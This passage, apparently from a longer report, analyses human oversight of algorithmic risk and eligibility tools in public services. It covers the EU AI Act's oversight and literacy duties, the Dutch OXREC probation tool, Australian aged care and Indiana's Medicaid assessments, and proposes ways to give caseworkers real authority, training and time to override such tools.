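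The service had not met these conditions, so the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that the law prohibited its current use of OXREC. An individual officer could not have fixed this by being careful with her own clients.

### Oversight by design

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, which include assessing whether someone will reoffend and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The provider, which develops the system, has some duties, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it under its own authority, has others. A benefits agency is usually a deployer, but it may be both if it builds its own tool.

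Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stop it safely and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much a given tool needs is open to argument. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

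These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. They don't explicitly cover exhausting caseloads, or workers who could override an output but expect trouble for doing so.

Under the article, overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, because Skitka's students still followed many wrong recommendations just after hearing about over-reliance.

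The Act's most demanding human check applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage, and not to risk scores. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

### What the agency must provide

Article 26 requires an agency that deploys a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

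For mandated tools, the requirement that the overseer have authority is probably the most important. A manual that forbids staff to change a result, as Australia's does for home support levels, would be hard to reconcile with it. It is less clear whether an agency may require a caseworker to get a supervisor's approval to change a result. The agency could argue that the supervisor is the overseer, since Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff.

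On that reading, an agency could assign all oversight to a small team at headquarters. Article 26 would then not entitle the caseworker who meets the family to training or authority, though her name would still be on the decision.

The agency must also monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that normal use of the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register, and it must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Because of these duties, outsiders would have more to examine than a caseworker's signature.

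The rule on records is weaker, requiring deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The software faults in OXREC and in Allegheny County's tool went unnoticed for years, so an agency that kept logs for only six months would have lost most of the evidence. The logs also need not show what a worker thought before she saw the output.

### Staff literacy after the Omnibus

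Article 4 of the AI Act covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, but they must still take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

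The lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small companies. That concern is fair for a firm with five employees, but the amendment also applies to a national benefits agency. Such an agency could perhaps now comply with a short course that leaves staff unable to explain what a score means, as long as the course was a genuine attempt to suit their work.

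Official guidance may raise the standard in practice. The European Commission must publish examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives. Article 26 is also stricter because it requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have actual competence, though that duty does not apply yet.

### When the duties start

The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26. For tools that assess offenders or decide on benefits, these duties will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Union blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

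Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make existing systems comply. The Omnibus did not move that deadline, but a system now counts as existing if it is in service by 2 December 2027. An agency that introduces a tool in November 2027 will therefore have nearly three years to comply, while one that introduces the same kind of tool in January 2028 must comply at once.

An existing system loses this extra time if its design changes significantly after the cut-off. The Dutch inspectorate recommended that the probation service retrain OXREC periodically, which would be sensible for a model built on old Swedish records. If retraining counts as a significant change, a service that retrains its model in 2028 would have to meet the full requirements earlier than one that doesn't.

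Another amendment may help agencies check whether their tools discriminate. To do this, they often need data on people's ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The new Article 4a lets deployers use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and no other data would do, provided they protect the data and delete it afterwards. The probation service could perhaps use this power to check whether OXREC's neighbourhood score is a proxy for ethnicity, but Article 4a does not require anyone to carry out such checks.

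### Why OXREC counts as high-risk

The AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid treated OXREC as a high-risk system, which the probation service may use if it meets the Act's requirements. OXREC had appeared to the inspectorate at first sight to fall under the ban, since it predicts reoffending from personal characteristics, but a probation officer makes the final risk estimate and does not base it on profiling alone. Because OXREC has been in use since 2018, most of the requirements for high-risk systems apply to it from August 2030.

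The tool is therefore legal only because the officer exercises judgement. The same inspectorate saw risks to meaningful human intervention in the officers' training and in how the software presented the score. It did not say that officers merely copied the score, and they sometimes departed from it. But its two findings are in some tension, because the case for treating the tool as permitted weakens as officers rely less on their own judgement in practice.

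The difference matters because the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with no extra time for existing systems to comply. If a court found that officers' judgements added nothing of substance, OXREC could already be prohibited, rather than a high-risk system with years left to prepare. The inspectorate did not reach that conclusion.

### Whether OXREC is AI at all

The probation service disputed the whole classification, arguing that OXREC is not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, consider this argument mistaken. Under the Act, an AI system may adapt after its introduction but does not have to, and most machine-learning systems in use don't adapt.

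The Act's definition separates AI from ordinary software by its ability to "infer", and whether OXREC has this ability is a harder question. The inspectorate reasoned that it does, because its developers trained it on prisoners' records, knowing who had reoffended and when. They used a statistical procedure to estimate how facts about a person relate to the chance of reoffending. Many machine-learning systems are trained in the same way.

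The statistician David Cox developed the procedure, called Cox regression, in the 1970s to calculate patients' chances of survival. The researcher chooses which facts to include and how they combine, and the procedure only estimates how much weight each fact gets. A more complex model, such as a neural network, can identify young people with many convictions as a separate risk group without the researcher specifying it. This difference is the best argument for calling OXREC statistics and not AI.

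Bijlsma and colleagues find the argument important but not decisive. Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists usually call it machine learning, so the label seems to depend partly on who is using the method. They also consider an exception that the Commission's guidelines make for simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OXREC doesn't seem to qualify, because no simple rule of thumb would reproduce its results.

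Under a broad definition of AI, the Act would cover many everyday statistical models, such as those that predict which students will drop out or which patients will develop heart disease, though not all of these uses would be high-risk. A narrow definition would exclude a tool that can affect whether someone goes to prison, which is the kind of use the Act was meant to regulate. The question remains open because the Commission's guidelines are not binding, although the head of the Dutch data protection authority has also cited OXREC as an example of AI.

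The inspectorate decided that the three tools for sexual offence cases are not AI, because people devised their scoring rules. But it also reported that the developers used data to build them, and it saw a risk of automation bias with these tools too. An agency that wanted to avoid the AI Act might therefore choose a tool that adds up points, even if its staff relied on it as heavily as on an AI tool. The GDPR and equality law would still apply to that tool.

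### Who carries the duties

The EU rules impose duties on organisations, not on individual workers. In Australian aged care, the law gives staff no authority to replace the funding level set by the algorithm. The table compares what each set of rules requires.

| Rule | Must staff be trained? | Must they be able to override? | Who is answerable? | What follows from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
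| GDPR, Article 22 | Not expressly, but a reviewer who doesn't understand the tool may not count | Yes, if the agency relies on her review to avoid the ban | The organisation responsible for the data | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Article 4 | The organisation must support their AI literacy | Not covered | Provider and deployer | Penalties under national law |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | The system must enable overseers to understand it | Yes, the system must allow it | Mainly the provider | Penalties under national law |
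| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Yes, if they oversee a high-risk system | They need the necessary authority | The deployer | Penalties under national law |
| Australian rules on home support levels | Assessors need clinical qualifications | No | A delegate signs, and the department runs the system | The client can seek a review, and the Ombudsman can recommend changes |

Public agencies may face only mild penalties for breaking the AI Act. National law may provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures as well as fines, and each country decides to what extent it will fine its own authorities. A warning can still matter if it is publicized. The Omnibus also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain an agency's documents through the AI regulator, which helps them ask better-informed questions.

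Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives the worker a defence or specifies what happens to a worker whose agency has failed in its own duties. If Molly worked in an EU country and her employer disciplined her for following a wrong rating, she could point out that it had not given her the training or authority to do otherwise. That might persuade a tribunal, but it would depend on employment law and the rules of her profession.

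## Ways to give staff effective control

The table lists measures that could give staff more of the authority, knowledge, time or willingness they need for effective control. A measure is marked "proposed" if no public service is known to have used it to improve oversight of a decision tool.

| Measure | What it mainly improves | Has a public service tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement before the score | Knowledge | Yes, in Douglas County |
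| Equal reasons for following and departing | Willingness | Proposed |
| Training on known failures | Knowledge | Yes, in the Colorado trial county, with no known pass mark or refreshers |
| Planted test cases | Knowledge | Proposed |
| Protected time for each case | Time | Proposed |
| Feedback on outcomes | Knowledge | Proposed |
| Logging and reviewing overrides | Willingness | Partly: Australian aged care planned it, to enforce a ban |
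| Direct override | Authority | Yes, in Dutch probation |
| Escalation | Authority | Yes, to supervisors in Allegheny County |
| Protection for good-faith departures | Willingness | Proposed |
| Testing staff with the tool before a mandate | All four | Partly: the Colorado trial, of an optional tool |
| Named senior owner | Authority | Partly, in Australian social security law |
| Published error rates | Knowledge | Partly: two English police forces published early accuracy figures |
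| Power to suspend the tool | Authority | Yes, in Dutch probation and Indiana |

A "yes" is weak evidence that a measure works, because hardly any of these services compared staff who had it with staff who didn't.

### Judging before the score appears

The software could prompt Molly, the invented social worker, for her own rating of a call before it displays the tool's. She could then change her mind, but the record would keep both ratings. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the decisions they made with an algorithm.

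Douglas County's teams worked in roughly this order and hardly ever changed their minds afterwards. People who have just argued for a decision may be reluctant to drop it, so a quick provisional rating without reasons might commit Molly less than a full discussion would.

Recording both ratings is worthwhile even if it changes no decisions, because the agency can then see whether staff agree with the tool independently or switch to its rating after seeing it. The Dutch government couldn't tell which was happening with OXREC. Recording both takes perhaps a minute per case.

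Molly's judgement may depend partly on her colleagues. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, held a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers and interviewed five who worked in job placement. They found that official systems register a decision as one caseworker's task, but caseworkers rely on colleagues' notes and ask for their views on difficult cases. If the software made Molly enter a rating before she could talk to anyone, her judgement might therefore be worse than usual. The agency could let her consult a colleague first, as long as neither of them had seen the score.

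### Reasons for following as well as departing

If staff must give written reasons only when they depart from the tool's recommendation, following it is always less work. An agency could remove that difference by asking for one sentence in every case, such as one stating the fact that most influenced the decision. But staff follow the tool in most cases, so this would add a lot of writing, and many staff would soon paste in a stock phrase.

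Asking for a reason only when Molly's first rating differs from the tool's would take less work. She would then write a sentence explaining why she kept her rating or adopted the tool's. She could avoid this by guessing the tool's rating and entering it first, so the sentence must be short enough that guessing isn't worth the trouble.

Green lists written justification for overrides among the existing practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Equal reasons have even less evidence behind them.

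### Training with a test at the end

Before an agency can train staff on a tool's known failures, it has to find them. This means comparing the tool's past outputs with what happened later and reading the files for cases where they differ. This may take longer than writing the course, but without it a trainer can only tell staff to be careful.

The course should spend more time on cases than on how the model works. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its errors. Examples of misleading scores, like those the Colorado trial county used, should cover each kind of error staff will meet.

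Slides for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Decision-Making in the Age of the Algorithm* summarise a small study of children's services, in which more than a third of practitioners ignored their tool and very few deferred to it. The slides recommend helping practitioners understand the tool so that they are more likely to use its advice. Getting staff to use the tool is a sensible aim if the advice is good, but an agency that judges its training by how many staff adopt the tool won't find out whether they can spot its errors.

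A test should include right outputs as well as wrong ones, or a trainee could get full marks by overriding everything. For example, it might have ten of each and require trainees to catch at least seven wrong outputs and override no more than one right output. Luck would still affect who passes. Someone who normally catches half of the tool's errors has about a one in six chance of catching seven or more, while someone who normally catches 80% has about a one in eight chance of catching fewer than seven. Trainees who fail should therefore get more practice and another attempt, and the agency shouldn't treat a pass as permanent.

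No experiment has established how often staff need a refresher. A service could find out for its own staff by mixing invented or altered cases, some with a wrong output from the tool, into the real ones without telling staff which they are. If the share of errors staff catch drops after eight months, the refresher should come before then.

Planting fictional cases in the normal workload is awkward. Experienced staff have to agree on the right answer to each case, and a supervisor must intercept it before anyone tries to visit the family. A separate test session is easier to run, but staff will be more alert than they are on a busy afternoon. The agency should tell staff in advance that it plants cases, or they will reasonably feel tricked.

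The results measure a service's performance more precisely than one person's. If Molly catches 10 of 20 wrong outputs, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. If 40 workers together catch 200 of 400, the range for the service is roughly 45% to 55%, or somewhat wider because some workers are consistently better than others.

### Time and feedback

Protected time means a minimum number of minutes per case that managers can't cut to raise output. It probably requires more additional staff than any other measure. Ten extra minutes on each of 24,000 calls a year comes to 4,000 hours, or two and a half full-time posts. If staff got the extra time only when their first rating differed from the tool's, and this happened in a fifth of calls, half a post would be enough. But Molly would then get no extra time on calls where she and the tool gave the same wrong rating.

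Adding human judgement later can cost much more. After the Australian Ombudsman found that automated benefit cancellations were unlawful, the government announced A$44 million to repair the compliance system. Most of it would go towards "human decision-makers", according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Shepparton News reported that the responsible department's secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee the repairs would take a long time because they involved IT systems, procedures and training.

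Feedback is cheaper but can easily mislead. If Molly hears only about closed calls that ended badly, she may start overriding every low rating. The agency could instead draw a random sample of closed and investigated calls each month, trace what happened to the families over the next six months, and show staff the results together.

Complaints and appeals provide faster feedback about the tool. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that older Australians made 989 review requests after the new assessment tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year under the old system. The increase doesn't show how many results were wrong, but it was a good reason to start reading the files. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* reports that the Ombudsman criticised the health department for making too little use of complaints to detect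 faults.

### Reviewing overrides

An agency that reviews only overrides teaches staff that overriding attracts attention. Reviewers should also read a random sample of cases where staff followed the tool. They should look for repeated reasons for overrides, because if 30 workers override the tool over the same missing fact, the form needs a question about it.

Green recommends that agencies track overrides to check for problems such as racial disparities. A worker's overrides may each look reasonable even though she raises the rating more often for Black families than for white families with similar histories.

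Some agencies may not want such records. A few of the American officials whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed worried that lawyers could use a tool's results as evidence for or against the agency in court. A file that shows a worker disagreeing with a tool that turned out to be right is even more awkward. The same officials had little contact with legal experts when creating or adopting tools. An agency should take legal advice before it starts logging, because staff who expect a log to appear in court will write it with a judge in mind.

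### Direct override or escalation

Under escalation, Molly can't override the tool herself and has to ask someone else. That person may be a supervisor down the corridor or, as in the Australian government's plan for aged care, a department in another city.

A central team sees unusual cases from the whole country, so it can treat similar ones alike and notice patterns that no single assessor would. Its members are also harder for an insistent family to pressure. But the team works from a file, and assessors often refer a case because the file doesn't capture what they saw.

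Capacity is a less obvious problem. By early June 2026, the Australian department had finalised 606 of the 989 review requests, according to Liao, or about 87 a month. If assessors escalated 1% of about 200,000 assessments a year, the central team would receive about 167 cases a month. An escalation may take less work than a formal review, and the department can hire more people. But if the team falls behind, assessors will learn that escalating a case mainly makes their client wait longer, and they will stop doing it.

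Many services would do better to let a worker's override take effect at once and have a central team later check a sample of overrides, along with every unusually large change. The team could correct a worker who is too generous without making other workers' clients wait. The service would have to trust its staff for a few weeks, which is difficult where, as in Australia, the department hasn't verified that all assessors are qualified.

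Requiring staff to escalate before they override a rating makes more sense when a mistaken override would have serious consequences and the case can wait. Approval for an expensive home modification might qualify. A visit to a child with unexplained bruises can't wait, so Molly should be able to raise a low rating and send someone the same day without prior approval. Closing a call with a high rating is riskier, so a quick check by a colleague seems reasonable.

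### Protection for departures in good faith

An agency could promise not to discipline a worker for departing from the tool, even if the decision turned out badly, as long as she considered the case properly and recorded an honest reason. She would then expect less blame for a mistaken departure.

Staff who had to follow the tool need the same protection. In *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the Australian health news site The Medical Republic accused the health department of forbidding assessors to correct the aged care tool and then blaming them for its mistakes. The department may have been right in some cases, since wrong answers by assessors do produce wrong results. But it can't reasonably blame an assessor who gave accurate answers when the tool assigned the wrong level.

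The promise shouldn't cover a worker who ignored the file or overrode ratings because of prejudice, and it can't bind a court, a professional body or a newspaper. Staff also have to believe it, and they will probably learn more from how managers treat the first colleague whose override goes wrong than from any written policy.

### Testing and responsibility inside the agency

Measures aimed at staff can do little if the tool shouldn't be in use. Green wants agencies to test how people and the tool work together before they adopt it. Researchers would first study how laypeople use the tool in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test the most promising designs with practitioners. The agency would adopt the tool only if decisions improved and staff could do the checking the agency expected of them. He reported that none of the policies he examined required such a test.

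An agency can also run the tool in the background for some months without showing staff the results. This reveals where the tool is wrong, but not how staff would respond to its errors. Both kinds of test delay any benefits from the tool, and people meanwhile depend on the old process, which also has errors.

Suppliers may not cooperate. Officials interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues said that procurement contracts discouraged companies from being open about how they developed and evaluated their tools. Agencies should therefore demand test data before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale.

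Australia's employment department, DEWR, did some of its checks after software had already cancelled people's payments. *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* describes a legal review of whether benefit decisions followed the legislation and an independent review that compared the IT system with policy. These are good checks, but they would have helped the department more if it had done them before the cancellations.

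One senior official should sign the decision to adopt the tool and answer for it afterwards. She needs control over the training budget, the caseloads and the contract, because otherwise she would be blamed for problems she couldn't fix. She should also be close enough to the tool to follow its errors. The secretary who answers for Australia's automated benefit decisions is probably too far removed to do this.

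That official should publish how often the tool misses danger and how often it raises a false alarm, along with the same two figures for staff using the tool. The figures for staff using the tool matter more to the public, since an accurate model can still lead to poor decisions. Publication is partly meant to expose the agency to criticism and lawsuits, but that exposure gives agencies a reason not to measure errors at all unless a law or an auditor requires it.

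### Suspending a tool in Indiana

A power to suspend a tool is useful only if someone is willing to use it and the service can manage without the tool. Indiana briefly used this power in 2026. In January, its case managers had started using the interRAI assessment system to decide who could get a Medicaid waiver, which pays for disabled people to live at home instead of in an institution. Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool* (2026) reports that the state had previously approved nearly everyone, while its internal estimates suggested that about 90% should qualify. Denials then rose quickly.

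The state intended some increase, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the tool was wrong. On 31 August the state paused decisions on pending assessments to check whether case managers were assessing people consistently. It ordered new assessments for people facing a denial, with mentors and specially trained assessors working alongside the usual case manager. It also began withdrawing denials that were under appeal. Decisions resumed about five weeks later.

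The state responded much faster than the Dutch probation service, which took seven months to stop using OXREC. But the state didn't announce the pause, and The Arc of Indiana, a disability rights group, learned of it only by filing a records request. A person who was denied in July and gave up might never have known that others were getting a new assessment.

The state attributed the problem to variation among case managers and said it was "fully confident" in the tool. The Arc's chief executive agreed that the tool wasn't the fundamental problem, but her organisation was still asking how the state turned assessment answers into eligibility decisions. Neither better-trained case managers nor a sound questionnaire can fix a flaw in that step. Until the state publishes its method, outsiders can't tell whether it has fixed the right part of the process.

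### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green worries most about staff being blamed while the tool stays in use. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

He objects to the first group because an agency can escape the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion doesn't solve the problem either, because people often use it in the wrong cases. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people.

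"Meaningful" oversight usually means that the reviewer can disagree with the tool, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. Green argues that many officials can already disagree but do it badly, and that explanations can make matters worse. Weighing all the relevant information is difficult even for people who don't defer to the tool. In experiments, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without noticing.

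Green argues that asking people to oversee a tool when they can't do so effectively is harmful because it makes a faulty tool look safe. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, partly because judges kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it changes no sentences, and that if it does change them, the court's worries about errors and bias return.

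Human oversight also shifts blame onto the staff who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators had been careless, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose such a system more responsible than the people who used it.

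He adds that even perfect reviewers couldn't justify a tool whose purpose is unjust, and that a reputation for careful review would make such a tool harder to oppose. He therefore wants agencies to provide a written justification for using the tool at all and evidence that their form of oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council has held a public meeting and voted.

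Green suggests that the right mix of people and tools depends on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. Here is a simplified version of his scheme.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | People decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
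| More trustworthy tool | The tool mainly or wholly decides | People decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

### When to keep the override

Green is right to put the burden of proof on agencies. An agency that cites its staff as a safeguard should be able to say how many errors they catch, but almost no agency can.

His evidence that people override tools badly is weaker for casework, because much of it comes from prediction experiments, often with laypeople who couldn't phone a school or ask a neighbour. He acknowledges that Allegheny's staff caught many errors. In the Colorado trial, which came after his work, children did better when teams could consult a score and then decide freely. His advice to improve or drop a tool that omits an essential fact is also too strict for social work, because no form can include every fact that might matter.

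Human review is worth keeping where staff regularly learn relevant facts that the tool doesn't use and have time to check them. It is especially valuable for rare cases, because the model has little data on them.

The case against letting staff override the tool is strongest where the rules are clear, tests have shown that the tool applies them correctly, and staff have no facts beyond those the tool uses. Overrides would then mostly replace right outputs with wrong ones and bring back the inconsistency of the old Dutch student grants office. Staff should still be able to correct wrong inputs.

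Many mandated tools fall between these cases, and people will disagree about where. The Australian government and its critics disagree about how much discretion aged care needs. But whichever side is right, Green's scheme doesn't support a binding algorithm until someone has shown that the algorithm is trustworthy.

### Redesigning a service with a half-day course

Suppose Molly is one of 60 call handlers in a county that receives 24,000 calls a year about children. All handlers must use a risk tool and are given a half-day course on its screens and categories. Those who depart from the tool's rating must give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval, while those who follow it need to do neither.

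The county should start by comparing old ratings with what later happened to the children. If the tool is no better than the handlers were without it, the county should suspend the mandate and needn't redesign anything. The tool may instead be useful but often wrong about newborns and families who have recently moved to the area.

The software should ask handlers for their own rating of each call before showing them the tool's rating. At a minute per call, this would take 400 hours a year, or about a quarter of a full-time post.

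The county should also redesign the half-day course. Handlers can learn to use the screens from a short guide and spend most of the session on practice cases, including newborns and recent arrivals with misleading ratings. A test at the end would show who needs more practice.

The third change would give handlers more authority. Molly should be able to send someone to a child with a low rating without asking anyone, and to close a call with a high rating once a colleague agrees. She would write one sentence whenever her first rating differed from the tool's, whichever rating she followed. The county would promise in writing to support handlers who overrode the tool in good faith.

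These changes should come before extra minutes for every call, because the new records will show where handlers need the time. The county could test the changes by introducing them in a random half of its teams, and in the rest six months later. Just before the remaining teams start, all 60 handlers would assess 20 planted cases, ten with a right rating and ten with a wrong one. The results below are invented. The last row assumes that a wrong decision is equally bad in either direction and that the tool is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 real calls.

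| | Teams with the changes | Teams still waiting | Always following the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings caught | 165 of 300 (55%) | 99 of 300 (33%) | 0 of 300 |
| Right ratings overridden | 9 of 300 (3%) | 6 of 300 (2%) | 0 of 300 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 real calls | 72 | 85 | 100 |

The difference in errors caught is too large to be chance, but the difference in correct ratings wrongly overridden, nine against six, could be. That second difference still matters a great deal because correct ratings are much more common in real work. If the changes actually raised wrongful overrides by three percentage points, they would add 27 wrong decisions per 1,000 calls and correct only 22. The next test should therefore include far more cases with a correct rating, and the county should count missed dangers separately from unnecessary visits.

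Some measurements have to come from real calls. The county should track how often handlers change their first rating to match the tool's. The tool is adding little if they almost never change it, and they are probably copying the tool if they almost always do. The county should also compare injuries and repeat reports between the two halves among children whose calls handlers closed, though 12,000 calls a year in each half may be too few to reveal a modest difference in serious harm. It should also check call length, the number of visits and whether overrides differ by ethnicity.

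If the teams with the changes catch no more wrong ratings than the others, the county should stop telling the public that its handlers are a check on the tool. It would then have to improve the tool, try a different form of review, or let the handlers decide without a score.
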